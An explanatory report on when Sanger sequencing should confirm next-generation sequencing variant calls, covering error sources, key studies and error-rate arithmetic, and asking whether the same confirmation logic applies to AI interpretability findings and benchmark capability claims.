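# Sanger Confirmation of Deep-Sequencing Results, and Whether Its Logic Carries Over to AI Interpretability and Evaluation

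## How Sanger sequencing confirms a deep-sequencing result

Sanger confirmation is the re-testing of a DNA variant by Sanger sequencing after next-generation sequencing (NGS) has found it. NGS, also called deep or high-throughput sequencing, reads millions of short DNA fragments in parallel. Sanger sequencing, which dates from 1977, is slower and reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time. Clinical laboratories use NGS to search many genes at once for the cause of a patient's illness, and many re-test the important findings with Sanger before reporting to the doctor. Geneticists have argued for more than a decade about when the second test is worth its cost.

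AI researchers also have fast methods that produce thousands of findings, and they need to know which ones to trust. This report asks whether AI could have an equivalent of Sanger sequencing. No published work appears to have developed this analogy, so each parallel needs its own argument. Whether the parallels hold depends largely on what the laboratory check involves.

### From blood sample to variant call

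DNA is a sequence of bases, each of which is A, C, G or T, and people have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A variant is a place where a person's sequence differs from the reference genome, a standard human sequence that laboratories share. Someone with the variant on one copy is heterozygous for it, and someone with it on both is homozygous. The different versions of the sequence at a position are called alleles.

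*Sanger Validation of High-Throughput Sequencing in Genetic Diagnosis* (De Cario, Kura and colleagues, 2020) describes a heterozygous variant in the gene *LTBP2* in a patient at a hospital in Florence. At one position, one of the patient's two copies of the gene had the usual C and the other had a T. The laboratory found the variant with a gene panel, which tests only genes known to be linked to a group of diseases.

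The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a professional body, set out the usual steps in its 2013 *ACMG clinical laboratory standards for next-generation sequencing*, which Rehder, Bean and colleagues (2021) updated in *Next-generation sequencing for constitutional variants in the clinical laboratory, 2021 revision*. The laboratory extracts DNA, breaks it into fragments of 100 to 500 bases and attaches short adapter sequences to the ends. For a panel, it must also select the genes of interest. One way is capture, in which synthetic probes bind to the matching fragments and the rest are washed away.

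Next, the fragments are sequenced. On Illumina machines, one of the two main types in clinics, they attach to a surface and multiply there into clusters of identical copies (Vestergaard, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021, *Next Generation Sequencing Technology in the Clinic and Its Challenges*). The machine then builds a matching strand on every fragment, one base per cycle. In each cycle, it adds bases that carry a coloured dye and a chemical block, records the colours and removes the block. This produces a huge number of reads, each often between 50 and 400 bases long, with no record of where in the genome they came from.

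Software has to work that out. An alignment program places each read where it best fits the reference genome. A second program, the variant caller, then uses all the reads covering a position to make a variant call, which is a decision about whether the sample differs from the reference there. According to *Best practices for variant calling in clinical sequencing* (Koboldt, 2020), most callers use Bayesian statistics to find the pair of alleles that would best explain the reads. If the *LTBP2* patient had C on both copies, every T among the reads would have to be a separate mistake, whereas a heterozygous patient should yield about as many Ts as Cs.

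Laboratories judge a call mainly by three numbers. The first is read depth, the number of reads that cover the position, which was 199 for the *LTBP2* variant. Koboldt gives typical averages of 30 to 60 for a whole genome, over 100 for an exome (the protein-coding part of nearly all genes) and several hundred for a panel.

Allele fraction is the share of those reads that carry the variant. It should be near 50% for a heterozygous variant and near 100% for a homozygous one. The *LTBP2* reads split 107 to 92, which is consistent with chance variation around 50%. A fraction far from both values suggests that the call may be wrong. In *A machine learning model to determine the accuracy of variant calls*, van den Akker, Mishne and colleagues (2018) re-tested 7,179 NGS calls with Sanger sequencing. Sanger did not confirm 513 of the calls, and 505 of those had an allele fraction below 30%.

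The quality score gives the caller's estimate of the probability p that a call is wrong, using the logarithmic Phred scale, Q = −10 log₁₀(p). A score of 30 means one error in a thousand, and the Florence laboratory required both a score and a depth of at least 30. The *LTBP2* call scored 3,197. Taken literally, that is an error probability of about 10⁻³²⁰, and no laboratory process is that reliable. The score is better understood as a measure of how poorly random reading errors would explain the data, assuming the reads come from this place in the genome. If they come from somewhere else, a call can score highly and still be wrong. Van den Akker and colleagues found several calls with scores above 1,500 that Sanger did not confirm.

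### The same variant in a Sanger trace

To check the call, the Florence laboratory designed two primers, short pieces of synthetic DNA that match the sequence on either side of the position. In the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), an enzyme starts from the primers and repeatedly copies the stretch between them, until the copies vastly outnumber the other DNA in the tube. The patient's two copies of the gene should multiply equally.

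The sequencing reaction copies this product again, but the mixture now includes a few chain-terminating bases, which lack the chemical group that the next base would attach to. Copying stops whenever the enzyme uses one. This happens at random, so the reaction produces fragments of every possible length, each ending in a dye whose colour identifies its last base. (Vestergaard and colleagues describe the older form of the method, which uses a separate reaction for each of the four bases.) The machine sorts the fragments by length and records the colours in order as a trace, a row of coloured peaks with one for each base. At a heterozygous position, some fragments of the same length end in C and others in T, so two peaks of different colours overlap, each lower than a single peak would be.

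In the *LTBP2* patient, the first Sanger trace had only one peak at the variant position, a T. If Sanger was right, as is usually assumed, the patient was homozygous and the NGS call was wrong. The laboratory checked the primer binding sites for known single-base variants, found none, and then designed a new pair of primers further out. The new trace had both peaks, consistent with the NGS call. It also showed that two bases were missing from one of the original primers' binding sites. That primer had presumably failed to bind to the copy with the deletion, so PCR had amplified only the other copy.

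The second Sanger attempt confirmed the deep-sequencing result and corrected the first attempt. Geneticists use the term orthogonal confirmation for re-testing a result with a method whose errors have different causes. They also treat Sanger as the reference method, which means they accept its result when the two methods differ, but the *LTBP2* case shows that this is a convention.

### Where each method goes wrong

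| Source of error | NGS | Sanger |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical sequence elsewhere in the genome | Yes | Yes, if the primers fit both places |
| Too few reads | Yes | No |
| Strand bias | Yes | Not in this form |
| Variant that stops PCR from copying one allele | Yes, if the panel relies on PCR primers | Yes |
| Variant in only some of the patient's cells | Less often, given enough depth | Yes, below roughly 15–20% |
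| Mixed-up samples | Yes | Yes |

The most troublesome NGS errors come from alignment. The genome contains many repeats, as well as pseudogenes, which are non-functional copies of genes that differ from the original at only a few positions. A short read from a pseudogene may match the real gene just as well. ACMG warns that this can cause false positives, where a harmless difference in the pseudogene looks like a variant in the gene, and false negatives, where reads with a real variant align to the pseudogene and the variant goes unnoticed.

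*Quantitative Analysis of Pseudogene-Associated Errors During Germline Variant Calling* (Podvalnyi, Kopernik and colleagues, 2025) examined the genomes of 13,307 people and found that in 4.9% of them, pseudogene reads had led to a false call of a variant that automated rules classed as disease-causing or probably disease-causing. The false calls had allele fractions of about 25 to 30%, well below the 50% expected of a true heterozygous variant. None of the false calls appeared when the team re-analysed the affected samples with DeepVariant, a caller that uses machine learning.

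Misplaced reads can also disguise a real variant. *PRKRAP1 and Other Pseudogenes in Movement Disorders* describes a patient with an inherited movement disorder that requires a fault in both copies of the gene *PRKRA*. Normal reads from a pseudogene were mapped to the gene, making the patient's homozygous variant look heterozygous, which delayed the diagnosis. Sanger sequencing showed that the variant was homozygous.

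Low depth is a simpler problem that can cause both missed variants and false positives. If reads sample the two copies of a gene evenly, the chance that all *n* reads miss a heterozygous variant is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 3% with five reads, 0.1% with ten, and roughly one in a billion with 30. Variant callers require more than one supporting read, so the real risk of missing a variant at low depth is somewhat higher. False positives are also more likely with few reads, because a couple of misread bases then make up a large share of the total.

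A real variant should turn up in reads from both strands of the DNA. Strand bias is when the reads showing a variant come mostly from one strand. Koboldt shows a false call in which all but one of the reads with the supposed variant came from the reverse strand, while the normal reads came equally from both. This pattern suggests a fault in the chemistry or the alignment.

Sanger's characteristic failure is allele dropout, in which PCR copies one allele and leaves out the other, as in the *LTBP2* case. In *Systematic Evaluation of Sanger Validation of Next-Generation Sequencing Variants*, Sanger at first failed to find what NGS had found in 19 of 5,660 cases, and Beck, Mullikin and Biesecker (2016) suspected variants under the primers in four of them. A variant outside the primer sites can also cause dropout. Shestak, Rumyantseva and Zaklyazminskaya (2025), in *Allelic dropout in the endoglin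 (ENG) gene caused by common duplication*, describe a 71-year-old woman with an inherited disorder of the blood vessels and a damaging variant in the gene *ENG*. Her son and her niece had clear signs of the same disease, but Sanger sequencing found no variant in either. The laboratory had the niece's test repeated elsewhere with the same primers, and the result was again negative. Both relatives carried a harmless six-base duplication near the variant, which kept PCR from copying that allele. Three primer pairs failed, but a fourth, which left the duplication outside the copied stretch, revealed the disease variant in both relatives.

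Sanger is also weak on mosaic variants, which arise after conception and so are present in only some of the body's cells. The trace averages over all the DNA in the tube, and a small second peak is lost in background noise. *A Mechanistic Framework for Somatic Mosaicism in Autoinflammatory Diseases Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* (Krishnakumar, Tabolacci and Rigante, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at roughly 15 to 20%, though some variants can still be seen below that. In a dilution test in *A Systematic Assessment of Accuracy in Detecting Somatic Mosaic Variants*, three of five variants were still easy to see at 10% and the other two were barely visible. At 1%, none of the five could be seen.

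Sanger testing can also miss a mutation because the person reading the trace overlooks it. *Pitfalls in genetic testing* (Djémié, Weckhuysen and colleagues, 2016) collected 28 cases in which Sanger testing missed a mutation in *SCN1A*, the main gene behind a severe childhood epilepsy, and NGS later found it. In nine of them, the mutation was plainly present in the trace and the analyst overlooked it. In another case, where the mutation was probably mosaic, the analysis software ignored the peak as too low, although NGS found the mutation in 27% of reads on a first run and 32% on a second. The collection contains one mutation that NGS missed and Sanger found, an A changed to T in the middle of a run of As. Djémié and colleagues point out that these counts are poor evidence about which method is better, because patients with a negative Sanger result often go on to NGS, while few with a negative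 NGS result go on to Sanger testing.

Errors that both methods can make matter most for confirmation, because Sanger sequencing gives little protection against them. Allele dropout can affect Sanger and also NGS panels that select genes with PCR primers instead of capture probes. *Allelic Dropout Is a Common Phenomenon That Reduces the Diagnostic Yield* reports three dropout events on such a panel and three in Sanger sequencing among 232 patient samples. Pseudogenes can also cause Sanger errors if the primers fit both sequences. *Polymorphisms in the glucocerebrosidase gene and pseudogene urge caution in clinical analysis* attributes one such error to a pseudogene variant that let the primers copy both. *SORD*, a gene behind some inherited nerve disease, matches its pseudogene at 2,295 of 2,320 bases, and *Biallelic variants in the SORD gene are one of the most common* describes the special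 primers it requires. Sanger will catch a sample swap only if the laboratory tests a tube from before the swap, which is why De Cario and colleagues favour using a separate portion of the patient's blood.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a reported variant that is not there, and a false negative is a real variant that the test did not report. The counts from van den Akker and colleagues fill half of the standard table:

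| | Variant present | Variant absent |
|---|---|---|
| **NGS call** | 6,666 true positives | 513 false positives |
| **No NGS call** | False negatives: not counted | True negatives: not counted |

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of reported findings that are real, is calculated from the top row as 6,666 / 7,179, or 92.9%. That is low for clinical NGS because the set was chosen to include doubtful calls. Sensitivity, the share of real variants that the test finds, depends on the left-hand column, which is missing the number of real variants that NGS failed to find. Sensitivity would be 99% if NGS had missed 67 real variants and 91% if it had missed 667, but the PPV would be 92.9% in either case.

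PPV also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a test gives 10 false positives for every 10,000 people. Among 10,000 patients, 15% of whom have a real variant to report, it gives 1,500 true positives and 10 false ones, so its PPV is 99.3%. If the same test is used on healthy people, 1% of whom have such a variant, there are only 100 true positives for every 10 false ones, and the PPV drops to 91%. Lincoln, Farwell Hagman and colleagues (2023) account for this in *Determining and Validating Germline Variant Confirmation Criteria*. In their example, a test of the breast-cancer genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* needs 300 correct variants in its validation study if it is for patients, and 900 if it is for general screening.

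All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the reference method is correct. If the Florence laboratory had stopped at its first trace, it would have recorded a correct NGS call as an error. van den Akker and colleagues guarded against this by re-testing every unconfirmed call on at least two different PCR products.

### Present is not the same as harmful

Sanger sequencing checks only whether the variant is really there (analytical validity), not whether the laboratory is right about what it means for the patient's health (clinical validity).

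De Cario and colleagues found a second *LTBP2* variant in another patient. The first variant changes one amino acid in the protein, while the second changes the DNA but not the protein's sequence. Sanger sequencing confirmed both, but the traces don't show which is more likely to cause disease. Geneticists judge that from other evidence, such as how common the variant is in healthy people, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, and how it probably affects the protein.

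The two kinds of validity can come apart in practice. In one of the *SCN1A* cases the laboratory did not list the mutation in its report because it lay eight bases outside the coding sequence, where the staff considered it insignificant. The failure there was one of interpretation, and a second sequencing run would not have mended it. (The "clinical PPV" of Lincoln and colleagues, despite its name, belongs on the analytical side. It is the chance that a positive report names a variant that is really there.)

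### Two kinds of AI finding

Attributions are claims about which part of a system is responsible for something it does. When a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", an attribution might credit the word "Eiffel" in the input, one of the thousands of components inside the model, or a feature. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained dictionary, and often give each one a verbal label such as "French cities". Software can produce attributions in bulk by scoring every component at once. Attribution patching, for instance, uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, which measures how the output changes when one component's activation is replaced with its value from another input.

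Capability claims start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model answers several hundred chemistry questions, a program marks the answers, and the developer reports a percentage. People then read the percentage as a statement about what the model can do, such as that it knows chemistry at the level of a graduate student. With many models and benchmarks, these claims also accumulate quickly.

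The distinction between analytical and clinical validity has a rough counterpart in both AI interpretability and evaluation. A component can affect a model's output even if its label misdescribes what the component does. Likewise, a score can be free of marking errors without being good evidence of the ability it is named after.

### Four properties of a Sanger-like check

Sanger sequencing can confirm an NGS call because it is slower than NGS, is independent of it, has a low error rate and tests the same question. The analogy with AI depends on whether any available check has all four properties.

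Sanger sequencing is slow, and covering a whole genome with it is expensive. Laboratories therefore screen with a faster method, deep sequencing, and then decide which of the candidate findings to check with Sanger.

Sanger confirmation is useful mainly because its errors are largely independent of NGS errors. Suppose that one NGS call in 100 is false, and that Sanger would wrongly agree with one in 100 of those. Then only one call in 10,000 is both false and confirmed. The rate is this low only if the two methods fail for different reasons. The niece in the *ENG* family tested negative at two laboratories, but the second result added almost no evidence because it relied on the same primers.

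A reference method's disagreement with the screen is good evidence that the screen is wrong only if the reference method has a low error rate. Sanger sequencing has a strong but imperfect record, and its reliability depends on the kind of variant. If the variant might be mosaic, for example, the absence of a Sanger peak is only weak evidence that the variant is absent.

The last property is easy to overlook in genetics because NGS and Sanger both determine which bases a person has at a given position, so their answers are directly comparable. A laboratory experiment on the *LTBP2* protein would be slower than NGS, fully independent of it and perhaps very accurate, but it could not confirm the call because it would test whether the variant does damage, not whether the patient has it.

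## The case for confirming every reported finding

### The 2013 rule and the harm behind it

When ACMG issued its standard in 2013, clinical NGS was new and few laboratories had a long record of its mistakes. The college judged that most machines then in use had "appreciable" false-positive rates. It recommended confirming the final result of every diagnostic test with a second technology, usually Sanger sequencing. It considered confirmation essential wherever the false-positive rate was high "or not yet well established", so a laboratory that did not know its rate had to confirm, even if the rate later turned out to be low.

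The standard was voluntary, and the college expected the rule to change. A laboratory could drop confirmation after gaining extensive experience with NGS and validating its own process on every type of variant. Insertions and deletions needed particular care because they are harder to detect and describe than single-base changes.

False positives matter mainly because patients act on them, and the cost of an extra Sanger test is small compared with the harm that can follow. In *Software-assisted manual review of clinical NGS data*, Muzzey, Kash and colleagues warn that an uncorrected error in a hereditary-cancer test may lead a patient to have unwarranted screening or surgery. For *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, surgery can mean removing healthy breasts or ovaries. For a child with an unexplained illness, the more likely harm is a wrong diagnosis, which may also end the search for the right one.

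Muzzey and colleagues, who worked for the testing company Counsyl, accept that doubtful calls need confirmation, but not that it has to be by Sanger sequencing. In more than 15,000 cancer screens, they found 1,719 ambiguous calls at 42 sites, all with allele fractions below 30%. Trained reviewers inspected the raw reads and classified 1,711 of the calls as clearly real or clearly false, and the other eight as mosaic. Sanger results matched their classifications in samples chosen from all 42 sites. But the reviewers were looking at the same reads as the software, so they could not have noticed a mistake made before sequencing, such as a mislabelled tube.

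ACMG made one exception, allowing laboratories to report some lower-risk incidental findings (those unrelated to the reason for the test) without confirming them first if the report said they were unconfirmed. *ACMG Issues Guidelines for Labs Offering Clinical NGS Tests* (Heger, 2013) quotes David Bick, who directed a genomics laboratory at the Medical College of Wisconsin, as objecting that "in the real clinical world, someone will overlook that warning." Sanger sequencing had already refuted some NGS results in Bick's laboratory.

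### What 20,000 cancer panels showed

The largest study on this side of the argument came from Ambry Genetics (2016), which sells genetic tests. It covered 20,000 patients who had a 47-gene hereditary-cancer panel. The company used Sanger to re-test all 7,845 variants found by NGS that were not common polymorphisms. Sanger confirmed 98.7% of them and refuted 1.3%, or about 100. Most of the false calls were in complex regions, such as pseudogenes, long runs of a single base, and stretches rich in A and T or in G and C.

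A laboratory could try to remove those false calls without Sanger by requiring a higher quality score. Ambry simulated this by raising the threshold until no false positives were left. The stricter threshold also removed 176 variants that Sanger had confirmed, including 114 in complex regions and seven mosaic variants. In complex regions, the same problems that produce false calls often give real variants low scores, so no single cut-off separates the two groups.

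| Policy | False variants reported | Real variants lost |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive threshold, no Sanger | About 100 | 0 |
| Strict threshold, no Sanger | 0 | 176 |
| Permissive threshold, Sanger on every call | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row depend on Sanger being right, and the last column leaves out any variant that NGS missed even at the permissive threshold. Within those limits, the table is the best argument for confirmation. Sanger testing of positive calls cannot find a variant that NGS failed to report, but a laboratory that will run a second test can let doubtful NGS calls through, and some of them will be real. Without the second test, it has to choose between reporting false variants and discarding real ones. In Ambry's data, the strict threshold lost roughly 1.7 real variants for every false one it removed.

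ACMG had made the same point in 2013. It allowed laboratories to choose settings with higher sensitivity and more false positives if they would confirm the results by Sanger sequencing, and recommended stricter settings for incidental findings they would report without confirmation. Ambry Genetics later used the argument to warn customers that a "zero false-positive" rate might mean a test was missing about 2% of real variants.

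Many laboratories had reported no false positives from NGS. Aaron Elliott, Ambry's chief executive and a co-author of the study, replied that a few hundred validation samples cannot reveal the true rate. The company's figures support this. Its panels yielded about 0.4 variants per patient, so 300 patients would yield about 118. If 1.3% of calls are false and the errors are independent, about 21% of laboratories validating on that many patients would see no false positives and might conclude that they could stop confirming.

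Ambry had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its announcement presents Sanger confirmation as a sign of the company's quality, and Elliott condemned rivals for cutting prices by dropping such steps. Counsyl, which offered manual review instead, had the opposite interest. Ambry's interest is a reason to read its announcement warily, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

More seriously, the counts do not support confirming everything. A lab could keep the permissive threshold and send only the low-scoring calls to Sanger, a fourth policy that the table leaves out. If the strict threshold removes every false positive, re-testing the calls above it would have corrected nothing in this data set. Ambry's study proposed thresholds for deciding when Sanger is necessary. Ambry Genetics' current page, *Sanger sequencing to optimize accuracy*, describes confirmation "at specific, well-defined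 thresholds", which suggests that the company no longer re-tests every variant.

Defenders of the full rule can answer that a laboratory has to confirm every variant before it can tell which ones are safe to skip. They can point out that Ambry only knew where to put the threshold because it had re-tested all 7,845 variants. The study recommended setting thresholds only after processing thousands of samples. On a smaller scale, an academic laboratory described in *Next generation sequencing for clinical diagnostics* confirmed all 294 of its disease-causing or probably disease-causing variants from 2012 to 2015, then switched to confirming only those that failed a set of quality thresholds.

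### Swapped samples

High-scoring calls can also be assigned to the wrong patient. NGS laboratories often pool many patients' samples in one run, using short DNA tags to tell them apart. If two samples are swapped before tagging, the reads will be flawless and the quality scores high, but each patient will get the other's report. ACMG therefore gave checking the sample's identity as a second purpose of confirmation. De Cario and colleagues would limit Sanger mostly to borderline calls, but would still use it to match a variant to its patient, testing a different portion of blood.

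A Sanger test on the original blood can catch a sample swap because another patient is very unlikely to have the same rare variant. Suppose patient A has a disease-causing variant, patient B does not, and the laboratory swaps their samples. B's report will be positive. A Sanger test on B's original blood will not find the variant, and a laboratory that investigates should discover that A's negative report is wrong too. If neither patient had a reportable variant, the swap would go unnoticed, but both reports would still be correct.

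The rate of sample swaps is uncertain. *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice* estimates about one swap in 3,000 samples, based on experience with panels. At that rate, Ambry's 20,000 tests would have included about seven swaps, compared with about 100 false calls. *Genetic Sex Validation for Sample Tracking in Clinical Testing* reports no swaps inside two laboratories that processed 25,015 samples. However, in 110 cases the genetic sex did not match the sex on record, and the errors probably arose before the samples reached the laboratories. Of the 66 mismatches that investigators explained, 54 were due to clerical or shipping errors, eight to transplants and four to participants being transgender. The test could not detect a swap between two women or two men, so the true number of errors may be higher.

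These figures weaken the case for Sanger in two ways. First, if a clinic puts the wrong name on a tube, testing a second portion from that tube will confirm the mistake, and only a new blood sample would reveal it. Second, swaps are a good reason to check identity, but labs can do that without Sanger sequencing. *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice* recommends testing an independent sample from each patient for a small set of highly variable DNA positions, and releasing the genome data only if the results match it. This check covers every patient, including those with negative results.

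### Laboratories that still confirm

Many laboratories still follow the 2013 rule, although later guidance relaxed it. Koç, Atasoy and colleagues (2026), in *MCPH1 and DNA Damage Response Pathway Genes as Candidate Susceptibility Loci*, tested 185 breast-cancer patients in Izmir whose standard panels had found no cause. They reported 20 single-base changes and small insertions or deletions, and Sanger sequencing confirmed all 20. Nineteen of these were variants of uncertain significance, so the laboratory was confident they were present but did not know whether they contributed to the disease.

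ACMG recommended confirmation but did not require it, and according to Ambry's 2016 announcement, the College of American Pathologists left the decision to each laboratory. Koç and colleagues nonetheless say they confirm findings because both organizations require it. Some laboratories today may confirm findings more because they believe they have to than because they have a recent estimate of the error rate.

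Other laboratories confirm because the first result came from outside the clinical system. *Expanding access to genomic analysis and reporting in research studies* describes a service at the University of North Carolina that handles findings from research projects, most of which do not sequence in an accredited clinical laboratory. Its staff confirm a finding in their own accredited laboratory before it goes into a clinical report.

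In practice, "every variant" usually means every variant that Sanger can confirm. Koç and colleagues also found a copy number variant, a change in the number of copies of a stretch of DNA. They reported it as provisional because Sanger cannot confirm that type. A Korean programme described in *Genome Sequencing of Rare Disease Patients* confirms all diagnostic findings by a second method, except large rearrangements whose exact ends are unknown. In *Rare-ID*, a study of seriously ill infants, the researchers withdrew a statement that Sanger had confirmed every class of variant, when it had confirmed only the six small ones.

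Laboratories also relax the rule as findings multiply. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Tier Whole Exome Sequencing Following Abnormal Newborn Screening*, sequenced the exomes of 118 newborns in Taipei. The hospital used Sanger to confirm variants related to the abnormal screening result before reporting them. The exomes also contained 97 reportable incidental variants, and the hospital reported such findings without Sanger unless the family asked. Each child also carried, on average, about four variants for recessive diseases, which usually cause illness only when both copies of the gene are faulty. Confirming all of these as well could have meant up to five more Sanger tests per child.

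### Confirming every AI finding

ACMG's 2013 condition for confirmation, a false-positive rate "not yet well established", arguably fits AI findings better than it fits NGS today. Readers rarely have a measured error rate for claims such as that a feature represents deception or that a model can do graduate-level chemistry, and by ACMG's reasoning that alone is a reason to check them.

Confirming every finding is practical when the claims are few and important. Suppose a developer's decision to release a model rests on ten claims, some from benchmarks and some from attributions. A specialist might need two weeks to check each one, either by observing experts use the model on real tasks or by altering a component and measuring what changes. Several people could finish those 20 weeks of work in a month. The work is worth doing if a mistake in any of the ten claims could put a dangerous model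 into use.

The argument for a permissive screen carries over too. Attribution patching sometimes underestimates a component's effect. A researcher who plans no further test has to report only the top-ranked components, and may miss an important one further down. If the researcher plans to follow up with activation patching, they can keep the top 200 and use the second test to remove false positives. Similarly, a developer can set a low alarm threshold on a benchmark for dangerous abilities if an alarm leads to closer examination instead of an automatic ban.

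AI evaluations can also have an equivalent of a swapped sample. The evaluators may test an earlier version of the model, or test it with different instructions or safety filters from those the public will get. Rerunning the evaluation from the same configuration file would repeat the error, just as testing a second portion from a mislabelled tube would, so the check would have to start from the released system.

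In genetics, the report that leads to surgery is a positive one, so a rule to confirm every positive report is enough to cover it. A decision to release an AI model often depends on a negative claim, such as that the model cannot help an amateur make a weapon. A rule for AI would therefore have to require confirmation of every claim the decision depends on, whether positive or negative.

Genetics laboratories never tried to confirm every variant that NGS detects. As ACMG noted, an exome yields tens of thousands of variants and a genome several million, and laboratories filter out nearly all of them before considering Sanger confirmation. Still, *Reducing Sanger confirmation testing through false positive prediction algorithms* warns that confirming every reported variant will make NGS steadily more expensive as the number of reportable variants grows. Koboldt made a similar point in Clinical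 OMICs (2017) about tests that cover most or all known genes.

Interpretability researchers may want to report far more findings than a genetics laboratory does. If a sparse autoencoder yields 20,000 labelled features and a person needs half an hour to check each label, checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Automated checks would help, and they are easier to set up in AI than in genetics because a computer can run activation patching without anyone designing primers. But the number of possible findings can grow faster than the computing budget. A model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs that might act together.

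A more permissive screen also needs a more accurate second test, because more false candidates reach it. This is true even when checks take no effort. Suppose the second test wrongly passes 1% of false findings and never rejects a real one. Few NGS calls are false, so almost no errors would get through. But if a screen of model components produced 10,000 candidates, of which only 100 were real, the same test would pass all 100 real ones and 99 false ones, so about half of the "confirmed" findings would be wrong.

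Researchers with thousands of findings could do as the Taipei hospital did, confirming those that a decision depends on and publishing the rest as unconfirmed. Bick's objection would then apply to them as well, because someone could easily copy a feature label from a public database into another paper or a safety argument without the note that nobody has checked it.

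## The case against routine confirmation

Confirming every finding makes sense only if Sanger is usually right when it disagrees with NGS. Beck and colleagues, at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, tested this and found that the Sanger result was usually the wrong one. They concluded that laboratories should stop routinely confirming variants with good quality scores.

### Nineteen disagreements

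The data came from ClinSeq, a research project that began in 2006 with Sanger sequencing and switched to NGS when that became cheaper. The project ran both methods on the same people's DNA, so the team could simulate Sanger confirmation on a scale that few clinics could afford.

The team looked at five genes in 684 exomes. NGS had found 5,660 variants at positions that Sanger had also read in both directions. This count is per person, so a variant shared by 100 people counts 100 times. Team members inspected the Sanger traces by eye, as a clinical laboratory would, and did not see the variant in 19 cases.

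A laboratory that trusted Sanger would have thrown out all 19 as false positives. Beck's team instead ran Sanger again with both the original software-designed primers and new ones they had optimised by hand.

| Second round of Sanger sequencing | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the new primers showed the variant | 4 |
| The original primers showed it, and the new ones gave no usable sequence | 2 |
| Both sets of primers showed it | 11 |
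| Variant still not confirmed | 2 |

NGS had been right in 17 of the 19 cases. Allele dropout may explain the four in the top row, but Sanger confirmed the next 13 on a second attempt with the original primers, so the first run had probably failed for some reason other than primer design. The two calls that Sanger never confirmed had quality scores of 4 and 10, and the laboratory normally required at least 10.

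Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend settling disputes between a new test and the reference standard with a "fair umpire", a further test that may be imperfect but does not favour either side. A second Sanger run does not quite meet that definition, since it could repeat the first run's mistakes. But that bias would favour the first Sanger result, which makes the 17 reversals more convincing. The team re-tested only the disagreements, so any error that both methods made would have gone unnoticed.

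### Two error rates

Sanger initially refuted 19 NGS calls and was right about only two of them, or 11%. Sanger was still accurate, wrongly refuting only 17 of 5,658 real variants, about 0.3%. But NGS was wrong even less often, in two of 5,660 calls, or 0.035%.

Let f be the share of NGS calls that are false, and r the chance that a first Sanger test fails to show a real variant. If Sanger never confirms a false call, the share of refutations that are correct is

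f / (f + (1 − f) × r).

When f and r are equal, a refutation is about as likely to be wrong as right. The table keeps r at 0.3% and varies f, using the error rates from three studies.

| NGS calls that are false | First Sanger refutations that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.035% (Beck and colleagues) | 11% |
| 0.3% (equal to Sanger's rate) | 50% |
| 1.3% (Ambry Genetics) | 81% |
| 7.1% (van den Akker and colleagues, doubtful calls included) | 96% |

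So the same Sanger test can be useful in one laboratory and misleading in another. A check is worth trusting over a screen only if it wrongly rejects real findings much less often than the screen produces false ones. As the screen improves, the check therefore becomes less useful, even if its own accuracy stays the same.

The number of errors also depends on how a laboratory responds when a Sanger result contradicts an NGS call. If Beck's team had reported the NGS calls unchecked, they would have reported two false variants. If they had believed the first Sanger result each time, they would have removed those two but also lost 17 real ones. They avoided both kinds of error by investigating every disagreement, but it took 5,660 Sanger tests and 19 investigations to catch two false calls that already had low scores.

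Defenders of confirmation could reply that preventing one unnecessary operation justifies many tests. Beck and colleagues accept that a second test may be appropriate for findings with serious medical implications, and would leave that choice to the doctor who ordered the test. But Sanger is no more accurate when a finding is serious. If a *BRCA1* call has a high quality score and Sanger does not show the variant, the laboratory still needs to find out why before telling the patient that the result is negative.

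### How far the numbers reach

Two errors are too few to estimate the NGS error rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 11 false calls in 10,000. Even at the upper end, a first Sanger refutation would be right only about 27% of the time.

The choice of variants is a bigger limitation. The study covered only single-base changes, not insertions and deletions, which are harder for NGS. None of the five genes in the main comparison has a pseudogene, so it hardly tested the most troublesome source of NGS errors. The team also compared 19 genes, four with pseudogenes, and found no disagreements, but this covered only five people and 234 variants.

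The rules for including a call also favoured NGS. The team considered a position only if at least one person had a variant call there with a score of 10 or more. A weak false call that appeared in just one patient would therefore never have entered the count, though a diagnostic laboratory might have to deal with it. These choices may explain much of the gap between Beck's error rate and Ambry's, since most of Ambry's false calls were in complex regions. (Biesecker also disclosed an advisory role at Illumina, which makes NGS machines.)

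Sanger sequencing may have performed unusually poorly in this comparison because the project used automatically designed primers on an industrial scale. A diagnostic laboratory might take more care over each test, but results from two hospitals suggest that the extra care makes less difference than one might expect.

### Florence and Madrid

The *LTBP2* patient was one of 218 people whose variants De Cario and colleagues checked in Florence. All 945 variants met the laboratory's quality thresholds, and the Sanger and NGS results at first disagreed on three of them. The NGS result was correct in all three cases, and allele dropout caused each discrepancy.

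In another patient, Sanger missed a different *LTBP2* variant and showed a nearby 11-base deletion that appeared to be on both copies of the gene. When the team replaced one primer, the variant appeared and the deletion turned out to be on only one copy. The original primers gave PCR products of a single length, while the new combination gave two lengths, 460 and 471 bases, as expected if one copy lacked 11 bases. The original primer's binding site was intact, but a common single-base variant lay just beyond it. De Cario and colleagues suspect that this variant made the copied DNA fold back on itself, blocking further copying. The usual precaution of checking the binding site for known variants would not have prevented the error.

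In the third disagreement, Sanger showed a *TGFB1* variant on both copies of the gene, while NGS showed it on only one. The team checked the result with an enzyme that cuts DNA at a short sequence which the variant destroys. This was a fairer test than another Sanger run because it involves no sequencing. The fragments showed that the PCR product contained both alleles, so the normal one must have been lost later, in the sequencing reaction.

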